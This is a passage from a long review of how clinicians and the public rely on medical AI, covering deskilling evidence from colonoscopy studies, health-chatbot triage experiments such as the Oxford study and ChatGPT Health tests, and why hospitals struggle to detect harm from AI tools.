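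Doctors could also learn a tool's weak points from their own cases if they heard how those cases turned out. None of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review gave clinicians feedback on their performance. This gap is strange, because Berger and colleagues found tentative evidence that people work better with AI when they learn the right answers.

### Which remedies have been tried on patients

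Only two of the review's 45 studies took place in real clinical settings. The review excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants and stopped its search in May 2025, but the newer trials described here also used written cases or stored images. The evidence above on explanations, displayed confidence, reading order and withholding uncertain AI output therefore comes from laboratory tasks. The case for training in a particular tool's failures is based more on reasoning than on trials.

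Two remedies are closer to measures already tried in practice. The red warnings in the Kenyan trial forced clinical officers to take a second look, but the officers seldom followed the advice fully. The MASAI trial is good evidence for letting software allocate radiologists' attention in breast screening, but the radiologists also saw the AI's marks, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the allocation.

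Jackson and colleagues also cite two hospital trials, one on preventing blood clots in children and one on emergency triage. In both, clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own first judgement, and patients' outcomes didn't change. These clinicians seem to have acted much like the veterinary radiologists who answered first and then ignored the AI, which is a reason to be cautious about requiring clinicians to answer before they see the AI's recommendation.

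A large hospital could test a display on its own staff by switching it on for randomly chosen shifts and planting errors in the AI's output, which someone would remove before they reached a patient. To detect a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of planted errors caught, it would need about 300 planted errors with the display and 300 without. It would also have to count the correct answers that reviewers changed, since reviewers who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

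## Loss of skill among clinicians who work with AI

Displays, prompts and reading orders can help doctors catch an AI's mistakes only if the doctors can recognise those mistakes when they look carefully. Doctors learn to do this through practice, and a system that does the work for them takes away some of that practice. If their skill fades, they catch a smaller share of the system's errors, and their approval protects patients less than it did when the hospital first decided to rely on it.

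### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) made the general case in "Ironies of Automation", a paper on operators of automated industrial processes. Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018), an article for pilots, quotes the paper's central passage, in which Bainbridge argues that designers who consider operators unreliable try to eliminate them, but still leave them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Operators also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

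Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to work out what has gone wrong. An experienced operator brings an industrial plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice keeps overshooting the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so someone who has spent years watching a machine may handle the controls like a novice just when the plant is malfunctioning.

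A radiologist who mostly approves an AI's reports is in a similar position. She needs her own judgement only for the few scans the AI gets wrong, many of which will be unusual. Wachter describes a related problem in the KevinMD interview. If AI takes the simple patients off a primary care doctor's schedule, the doctor is left with what he calls "a centrifuged sample of tough patients". She also loses the easy cases, which keep her familiar with what normal looks like.

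The argument is plausible, but researchers have to measure diagnostic skill to learn how fast it fades, or whether it fades at all in doctors who still see patients every day.

### Losing a skill, never gaining it and learning it wrongly

Deskilling is the loss of a skill a clinician once had. Never-skilling is a trainee's failure to acquire the skill because an AI system did the work from the start. A 2026 Perspective in Nature Medicine, as Developments Today summarises it, adds "mis-skilling", in which students learn an AI system's wrong answers as medical knowledge.

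Electrocardiograms can illustrate all three. A cardiologist who stops reading the tracings herself may get slower and less accurate. A resident who always sees the machine's interpretation first may never learn to read one. Another resident may learn from a machine that often mislabels a harmless rhythm as atrial fibrillation, and start making the same mistake on her own. This last resident is probably the worst of the three at supervising the machine, because she will agree with it when it is wrong, and her agreement will look like independent confirmation.

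Cottingham (2026) reports three ways never-skilling might happen. Students may never have to reason because the AI supplies the answers, they may not learn when to trust its output and when to verify it, or they may stop monitoring their own thinking and noticing when they are unsure. The second is a failure of calibration and could affect even a student who knows plenty of medicine.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

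The best-known evidence of loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies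 and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

Before AI was introduced, the clinicians found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%), an absolute fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and a relative fall of about 21%.

If the two groups of patients were alike, about six more people in every 100 went home with an undetected adenoma. Higher detection rates are associated with better cancer prevention, but Budzyń and colleagues don't estimate how many cancers a fall of this size would cause. Most adenomas never become cancer, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). The doctors found six cancers before and eight after. The study is too small to rule out a substantial change in either number,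 but it provides no direct evidence that the doctors missed more cancers or advanced adenomas.

### Other explanations for the fall

Patients in the later group were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from the rest, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. The reason matters a good deal, since in a Norwegian study described below, the odds of a sizeable polyp were more than twice as high in patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer as in patients with symptoms.

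Diagnostic colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Poland had suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for patients from the waiting list. The doctors may have been busier or seen a different mix of patients. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would help show whether they were hurrying.

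The results from days when the doctors used AI are hard to explain by lost skill alone. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. If AI helped by a similar amount in Poland and the patients had stayed the same, detection should have risen above 28.4%, unless the doctors had become much worse even with help. A change in the patients or the pace of work could have lowered detection both with and without AI. But chance could explain the difference between 28.4% and 25.3%, so the results are only a hint that something besides lost skill was involved.

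Budzyń and colleagues also argue from these figures that trials comparing only days with and without AI exaggerate its benefit if using AI has made doctors worse without it. In such a trial, AI would appear to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%.

The fall was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's fall could be due to chance. The centre with the highest starting rate fell the furthest. Unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, with or without AI, which may account for some of this pattern. This explains the overall fall less well, since detection dropped at all four centres.

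Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. If the AI was responsible at all, it seems more likely to have affected the clinicians' attention than their knowledge.

Doctors used to AI markers on the screen may look less carefully even when the AI is off. A letter by Levartovsky and Kopylov, published alongside van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cites an experiment in which people's eyes moved less over the bowel lining when they had AI. But the experiment recorded this effect while they were using AI, so it doesn't show that the habit persists without it.

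Van de Sande and colleagues accept the finding but think the alarm about it is misplaced. They describe it as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise part of a task less because a tool reliably does it, and turn their attention elsewhere, for example to exposing the whole bowel lining. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. The Polish study can't show whether the doctors improved at other parts of their work, because it didn't measure this.

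The Polish researchers have become more cautious. They told GI & Hepatology News that the size and consistency of the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". In their published reply to the letters, they more fairly call the work hypothesis-generating and say that better studies must determine whether the effect is genuine.

### Later studies, including null results

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas, so the figures in the table are best compared within each row.

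| Study | Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. Their rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The experienced doctors hardly changed.

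This is only partly reassuring. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. They also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may have paid it little attention, which would give them no reason to lose skill. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

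Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using AI. A Japanese study makes this harder to believe. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), doctors were also still using AI, which was in half the examination rooms at their centre. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors over three years. In procedures without AI, doctors with high detection rates kept improving and the others didn't change significantly. Ordinary improvement over three years could have masked some loss of skill, but probably not a fall as steep as the Polish one.

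Training with AI may even improve doctors' skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality than those who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

Patients may benefit overall even if doctors lose some skill. HMP Global Learning Network reports a conference presentation in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. The researchers matched the patients but didn't randomise them, and other aspects of care may have changed between the two periods.

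The evidence is therefore very thin. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study, which covered 19 doctors, one task and a few months. It found nothing comparable for reading scans, writing notes or diagnosing with a chatbot. Nearly 75% of clinicians worry about deskilling, according to an industry survey in AAMCNews' *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?*, and they may be right, but no one has yet shown that they are.

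### The problem for trainees

Experienced doctors who start using AI already have skills they could lose. Wachter told KevinMD that he knows what to ask OpenEvidence and can tell a good answer from a dumb one. First-year medical students often can't do either.

WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* describes a case in which an AI tool helped because the doctor knew what to ask. Raja-Elie Abdulnour, an intensive care doctor in Boston, had a patient on a ventilator who tested positive for one type of pneumonia. The team was ready to switch to a narrower antibiotic. Abdulnour remembered that the patient had tested positive months earlier and had not improved on treatment for it, and he wondered whether the test was picking up the old infection. OpenEvidence's answer was that this was possible. He checked the references, and later testing confirmed his suspicion.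 A trainee who asked which antibiotic suits that type of pneumonia might have received an equally accurate answer and given the wrong drug.

Wachter thinks trainees need some of the effort that AI removes. In AAMCNews' *Artificial intelligence in medical education*, he recalls that typing his own notes sometimes reminded him of a question he had forgotten to ask. A student who has an AI scribe from the first day never gets that prompt. Scribes can save senior doctors time, but they may deprive students of practice in deciding what matters in a patient's story. Wachter also points out that, until recently, the committee that decides whether to turn on scribes at his hospital had no educator on it.

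The proposed safeguards mostly try to put the effort back:

- Delayed access. Wachter suggests that students write perhaps fifty notes before they get a scribe.
- Answering first. He would like tools for trainees to ask for their diagnosis and then criticise it, instead of supplying one.
- Unaided practice. Rohini Ganjoo of George Washington University sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed, and Wachter would turn AI off periodically for qualified doctors too.
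- Supervised use. At the University of Missouri, students may have to work out which parts of an AI's answer are accurate and which it made up.

These ideas are sensible, but no trial seems to have shown that they preserve skill. The experiments in which doctors answered before seeing the AI's answer measured how accurate their decisions were, not what they learned. Wachter's model comes from aviation, where pilots must pass simulator tests every six months, but a test only checks that a skill has survived and doesn't by itself maintain it. A medical school could learn more by giving some students an AI scribe immediately and others only after they had written fifty notes themselves, then comparing the notes both groups write unaided a year later.

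Delay may also be wrong for some tools. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* quotes an editorial's concern that polyp detectors could become a crutch for trainees and hide their weaknesses until someone removes the tool. But a marker on a polyp shows the trainee where to look, so she can see what she missed. A finished list of diagnoses gives her much less to learn from, because it leaves out the questions that would have led her there. This could explain why AI might teach polyp detection and still harm diagnostic reasoning, though no study has compared the two.

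### Whether some skills can go

A clinician's loss of skill doesn't always harm patients. Wachter told AAMCNews that he can no longer read a map, "and that's fine". On the loss of skill in medicine, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025) said "who cares if more cancer is identified". If doctors with AI find more cancer than doctors ever did alone, regretting the skills they lose may seem sentimental.

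Simple arithmetic supports this more than critics of AI might expect. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28 of 100 patients before AI and in 34 with it, but in only 22 when it is off, because they have come to depend on it. If the AI is unavailable for a share *s* of patients, the average is

34(1 − *s*) + 22*s* = 34 − 12*s*

which stays above 28 until the AI is unavailable half the time. On these invented figures, occasional outages are a poor reason to give up the tool. The Polish figures, taken at face value, would reverse the conclusion, since detection with AI was lower than it had been before.

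An average doesn't show, however, that a software outage affects every doctor in the building at once. A hospital can postpone a routine colonoscopy until the software is working, but it can't postpone reading the brain scan of someone who has just had a stroke. Emergency skills are therefore worth keeping even if doctors seldom need them.

Unusual cases are a bigger problem than outages, because nothing warns the doctor that the AI is not helping her. Levartovsky and Kopylov point to serrated lesions, which look different from ordinary adenomas and can also lead to cancer. They write that AI does little to help doctors find these lesions, even where it improves the detection of adenomas. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI's marker may miss them even while her adenoma detection rate looks excellent. The Polish study left serrated lesions out of its main measure and acknowledges that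 any loss of skill could be greater for them.

A skill is safer to give up when people without it would soon notice mistakes. A wrong insulin dose, for example, soon shows up in the patient's blood sugar. Comparing the loss of clinical skill to the loss of map-reading is misleading because a driver whose navigation fails usually finds out on arriving at the wrong place, while a patient with a missed growth may not find out for years.

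Medical schools can probably stop teaching some material. Wachter chaired a national conference on AI in medical education, and the only topic everyone agreed to drop was the Krebs cycle, the series of chemical reactions by which cells get energy from food. He also doubts that students need to know how ten different seizure drugs work. But he wants them to know to ask a breathless patient about swollen legs, and to remain expert in diagnosis, "at least for now".

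Diagnostic skill is harder to give up because hospitals still rely on doctors to catch the AI's diagnostic errors. If trials show that a system is good enough to act alone, doctors can let the skill fade with little harm to most patients. Until then, a hospital that lets the skill fade but still requires doctors to sign off on diagnoses has lost its safeguard without replacing it. The hospital may not need every doctor to keep the skill, but it needs enough who can read difficult cases and notice when the system starts to fail.

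## How patients and the public rely on health chatbots

The safeguards for clinicians depend on someone who can recognise a wrong answer. A woman with no medical training who asks a chatbot about a pain in her side may not recognise one, and usually nobody else sees the answer before she decides whether to go to hospital, book an appointment or stay at home.

### Who uses them and who trusts them

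KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in early 2026 and found that 32% had asked an AI tool about their physical or mental health in the past year. More had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%), but many search engines now show AI summaries, so some people get AI advice without looking for it. A second poll in May by KFF (2026) found that 29% use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024.

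People who use these tools trust them much more than people who don't. Among those who had asked AI about their physical health, 69% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. A single poll can't show whether trust leads people to use chatbots or using them builds trust.

Many people's use of AI for health questions also doesn't match their trust in it. KFF's percentages imply that about 9% of adults have asked AI about their physical health without much trust in it, while about 13% trust it but haven't asked. Some of those who use it without much trust may have few alternatives. About one user in five said the cost of seeing a doctor was a major reason for turning to AI, and about as many cited having no regular doctor or being unable to get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% gave the second reason.

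Reliance depends on what people do with the answer. Of those who asked about their physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor, and of those who asked about their mental health, 42% followed up with a professional. Many questions don't need a doctor, so not following up isn't always over-reliance. But 16% of all adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek medical care. A wrong answer to that question is especially dangerous because it can keep someone from seeing the doctor who would have corrected it.

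### What the companies offer and what they disclaim

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. According to Mount Sinai, users can ask it questions, connect wearable devices and have it explain their laboratory results. Users in the United States can also link their medical records. *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* reports that OpenAI first released it to a small group of early users outside the EU, Switzerland and the UK. Anthropic introduced Claude for Healthcare, also in January 2026, and KFF notes that several large technology companies promote such products as personalised tools.

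Anthropic told Hiltzik that Claude presents its answers as general health information rather than medical advice, and makes clear that a formal diagnosis requires a professional. OpenAI's stated purposes for ChatGPT Health include advising people how urgently to see a clinician. That seems to require giving medical advice, since telling someone that her breathlessness can wait two days is a medical decision. Regulation may encourage companies to word their claims carefully. The FDA exempts products meant for general patient education and not for diagnosis, and Hiltzik thinks this exemption may cover chatbots.

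Hiltzik reports that researchers at Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, found that AI answers now rarely include a warning not to treat them as a substitute for medical advice. This probably matters less for calibration than it seems to, because an identical warning on every answer can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones, and they may learn to skip it, as the UCSF staff skipped their alerts. But the warning did tell new users that no professional had checked the answer.

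Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, gave ChatGPT ten years of data from his Apple Watch. ChatGPT's warning about his heart was so dire that he went to his cardiologist, who told him he was in excellent health. Topol, also a cardiologist, called the warning baseless and doubted the health grade that Claude had given Fowler. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how a user finds out about such a mistake, in this case from two cardiologists.

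### The Oxford experiment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how ordinary people use chatbots for medical decisions. It is probably the study Whyte cited against the JAMA article. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in plain language, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

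The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through an online platform in 2024 and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the medical conditions behind that choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site such as the National Health Service website.

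The table shows how well the models performed when the researchers gave them the full scenario, and how often they mentioned a relevant condition when participants asked the questions.

| Model | Right level of care, full scenario | Relevant condition, full scenario | Relevant condition, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

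Participants did much worse than the models alone. Whichever model they used, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that a little under half of its answers named one.

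Bean and colleagues say on their project's web page that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement than with chatbots. Their experiment supports this for naming conditions but not for choosing care, which matters more to a patient. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, told Science News that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. His explanation also fits the results for conditions better than those for care, because the models recommended the right care only 56% of the time even when given the full scenario.

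On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario, but in only 69% of conversations with participants, partly because participants left out information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only some of the necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the participant never mentioned any further symptoms.

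More relevant conditions were lost at the second point, between the conversation and the participant's final answer. A relevant condition came up in 69 of 100 conversations but reached the final answer in at most 34. Trusting the chatbot more would not have solved this apparent under-reliance. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

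In the most widely reported example, two participants described a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words. The first got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the second got advice to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of this kind of bleeding, which may explain the difference that Bean and colleagues treat as inconsistency. The first answer was still dangerous, because both participants had mentioned a terrible headache with a stiff neck, which is reason enough for urgent care. A doctor would also have asked how the headache began.

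Participants who used GPT-4o were also more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical questions, although their decisions were no better. They never learned their scores, so nothing in the experiment could have corrected their favorable impression.

### Whether acting the patient explains the result

Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who defend autonomous AI, could object that the participants were describing somebody else's illness. A person in pain can say exactly where it hurts and whether it is getting worse, while participants could only reread the text. They also earned just £2.25 each and had nothing at stake if they chose badly. AMIE's fairly good results with the Boston patients, who typed their own symptoms, partly support this objection, though Google built AMIE to take medical histories.

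Acting doesn't fully explain why chatbot users did worse, since the control group was also acting and still named more relevant conditions. Acting may handicap a chatbot more than a search engine, because a chatbot depends on the user's answers, so the control group's lead could shrink with real patients. But participants could calmly reread a description of their symptoms written by doctors, an advantage real patients don't have. Acting also doesn't easily explain why so many chatbot users left out a correct suggestion that was already on the screen.

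The models in the study are also old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether their users will do better. A company can't settle this by having one language model play the patient for another. When the researchers tried that, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results on a given scenario did not predict how well people had named conditions on it. The study therefore doesn't show how good today's chatbots are, but it gives a strong reason to test them with people before relying on their scores.

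### Testing ChatGPT Health's advice on urgency

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health on triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The researchers wrote 30 cases, each with and without findings such as blood test results. They varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played the symptoms down. For each of the resulting 960 messages, ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

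For cases with only one correct triage level, ChatGPT Health was most accurate in the middle of the range. It was right for 93% of semi-urgent and 77% of urgent cases, but only 35% of non-urgent cases and 48% of emergencies. When it was wrong about a non-urgent case, it usually recommended an unnecessary doctor's appointment, and it never sent the patient to an emergency department. In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

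The 51.6% figure for missed emergencies comes from 64 ChatGPT Health answers about just two illnesses, so it is not a rate for emergencies in general. ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 28 of 32 answers about an asthma attack and five of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a supplementary test on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it missed none in 128 answers. Pooling the two sets lowers the rate to 17%, which shows that it depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers choose.

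ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies but missed emergencies when the danger lay in how an illness was developing. In the asthma case, its explanation mentioned an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, then gave reasons for not treating this as an emergency, such as his ability to speak in full sentences. A user who had seen it handle a stroke correctly would have no reason to expect this kind of mistake.

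ChatGPT Health responded even less predictably to suicidal thoughts. It can show a banner linking to an American crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results. Ramaswamy and colleagues rightly say that people can't learn when to rely on a system that behaves like this.

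OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). A spokesperson told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that OpenAI was still improving its safety before a wider release. The criticism of the format is fair, since the test required a single-letter answer and did not allow clarifying questions.

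In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to six other models, though not to ChatGPT Health, to test how much the format matters. With the original prompts, the models underrated the urgency of the emergencies in 17% of answers. This rose to 50% when the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models reply in prose. It was 21% when they kept the rewording but required a single-letter answer.

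In a separate asthma case that the researchers wrote themselves, the effect was reversed. Three models picked the letter for emergency care in at most 24% of trials but recommended emergency care every time when they could write freely. OpenAI is therefore right that a single-letter test is a poor guide to conversation, but this doesn't show that conversation is safer. Every prose answer counted as a missed emergency recommended same-day care, which is better than waiting two days but could still be too slow. Many answers also recommended emergency care only under conditions that the patient had to check or report, and the Oxford transcripts suggest that patients may not report them.

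Newer models still underestimate the urgency of some serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Each model gave 50 answers to high-risk questions, and ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in four, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in 11. With so few answers, ChatGPT-5.5's true rate of underestimation could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

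### Why experience doesn't teach people when to trust a chatbot

A radiologist can compare an AI tool's output with her own reading, ask a colleague, and sometimes look up the biopsy result. Members of the public who use a health chatbot normally have no independent diagnosis to check its answer against and nobody else to review it, and they seldom find out whether it was right. No incident reporting system routinely collects the cases that turn out badly.

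Serious illness is also rare enough that even a useless chatbot can look good. Suppose that 1% of the symptoms people ask about are emergencies, and that a chatbot always says to wait. It would miss every emergency, but 82% of people who consulted it 20 times (0.99²⁰) would never have one, so they would see a perfect record. Their evidence is weaker than that of a doctor who has seen 20 correct answers in a row, because the doctor at least knows that the answers were correct.

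A chatbot's stated confidence gives little warning that its advice is wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot how confident it was in its advice. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency. One Oxford participant explained a choice by saying that the AI had seemed pretty confident.

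People also cannot reliably judge the advice by reading it. Shekar and colleagues reported in NEJM AI in 2025 that people rated inaccurate AI medical advice as trustworthy. Yet in KFF's May poll, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot, as were 69% of monthly users. In a 2024 KFF poll, 56% had said they were not confident about information from chatbots in general. The questions may not be quite comparable, but it would be worrying if confidence were growing with use, because users get so little feedback.

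### Compared with a web search or no care

A chatbot with the same error rate can save lives in one group and lead to deaths in another, depending on what people would have done without it. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 people have an emergency, the chatbot recognises it in 80 of them, and everyone follows its advice. If only 50 would have gone to hospital on their own judgement, the chatbot gets 30 more people there. If 90 would have gone, ten fewer people go with the chatbot than without it.

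The Oxford study found that people using chatbots were no better at choosing care than people using a web search. That comparison is becoming less meaningful, because AI summaries were in limited use on search engines in 2024 and are now common. The study also had no group that went without advice, so it can't show whether a chatbot is better than nothing. This gap matters because KFF found that 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000 gave the cost of a doctor as a major reason for using AI. For them, Wachter's comparison with a month's wait or a Google search is fairer than one with a prompt appointment. But they are also less likely to have a doctor who could catch the chatbot's mistake.

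People who refuse to use chatbots may also miss useful advice. Judging by its results on strokes, ChatGPT Health would probably give the right answer to someone unsure whether a numb arm and slurred speech are serious, who might otherwise have gone to bed without seeking help.

The better-supported uses of chatbots are those in which a mistake does little harm or a clinician will see the patient anyway. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* says that chatbots can help with translating jargon, summarising test results, preparing questions for an appointment and suggesting possible causes of symptoms. This is expert guidance rather than trial evidence, and the Oxford result gives reason to doubt that chatbots help with suggesting causes. Explaining results meets a real need, since 28% of the AI users KFF surveyed said a major reason for turning to AI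 was that their results had arrived before they could discuss them with a doctor. Patients should still take the explanation to the appointment, because models can make serious errors about scans with high confidence.

The evidence doesn't support letting a chatbot decide that a worrying symptom can wait. A sensible rule is to let its advice make one seek care sooner but never later. A false alarm like Fowler's costs money and causes anxiety, but false reassurance during an asthma attack can be fatal. Some symptoms call for emergency care whatever the chatbot says:

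- chest pain, or difficulty breathing, including an asthma attack that an inhaler doesn't relieve
- a drooping face, weakness on one side or slurred speech
- a sudden, very severe headache, or a severe headache with a stiff neck
- swelling of the face or throat, or other signs of a severe allergic reaction
- sudden confusion or unusual drowsiness
- nausea or vomiting with great thirst and frequent urination in someone with type 1 diabetes

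Anyone thinking about suicide should contact a crisis line (988 in the United States) or the emergency services, whether or not the chatbot suggests it.

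## Detecting harm inside a hospital or health system

A hospital can use an AI tool for years without learning whether the tool has harmed anyone. It should be much better placed to find out than someone who follows a chatbot's advice at home, who seldom learns whether the advice was right. A hospital keeps records, employs people who can recheck a scan, and often sees the patient again.

### Why the harm stays hidden

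When a radiologist accepts an AI's wrong answer, the record shows an ordinary report under her name, and many such errors are never discovered. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect failing systems, notes that the confirmed diagnoses needed to evaluate a tool often arrive late or are impossible to get.

Hospitals also tend to check the cases that an AI flags but not the rest. Suppose software reads 10,000 scans, 100 of which show a disease, and flags 500, including 80 of the 100. Doctors follow up the 500 and find the 80 patients. Nobody rechecks the other 9,500, so the records contain 80 successes and no misses. The software's sensitivity seems to be 100% when it is 80%. If an update makes it miss 40 patients instead of 20, the records will show 60 successes and still no misses, at least until some of those patients come back ill.

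A useful alert can look like a false alarm when treatment prevents the event it predicted. Suppose a sepsis tool flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would go into septic shock without extra treatment, and early antibiotics prevent 20 of those cases. Only ten patients then go into shock, so the alerts seem to be right 10% of the time instead of 30%. If the hospital looks only at patients who got no extra treatment, it is left mostly with those the tool rated as low-risk.

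The problem gets worse as doctors trust the tool more. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, simulated a tool whose predictions became inaccurate, and varied how closely doctors followed it. In the over-trusting version, nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% got treatment. This delayed the alarm substantially when the predictions had gone wrong mainly for high-risk patients, because few of those patients were left untreated to reveal the errors. Trust made little difference when the predictions had gone equally wrong for low-risk patients.

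Over-reliance can make a tool look more accurate. Hospitals may score a tool against the diagnosis in the final report, but the doctor who wrote the report had usually seen the tool's answer. Suppose the tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and the doctor corrects 30 of them without changing any correct answers. The final reports differ from the tool's answers in 30 cases, so its error rate appears to be 3%. If she checks less carefully and corrects only five, the tool's apparent error rate falls to 0.5%.

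Even with perfect records, serious harm may be too rare for one hospital to measure. Suppose a breast screening programme has been missing 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women and wants to know whether the rate has risen to 1.2 since its radiologists began using AI. A standard formula for the number of women needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

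where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% (two-sided), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The answer is about 98,000 women before AI and 98,000 after. A programme that screens 20,000 women a year would need almost five years of data from each period, and would then have to wait for the missed cancers to appear. If the rise were real, about 39 extra women would have had a missed cancer by then. Even the MASAI trial had only about half that many women.

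A hospital therefore has to measure events that are more common than deaths or missed cancers, such as wrong answers, and the share of those answers that reviewers catch.

### Measurements to make before launch

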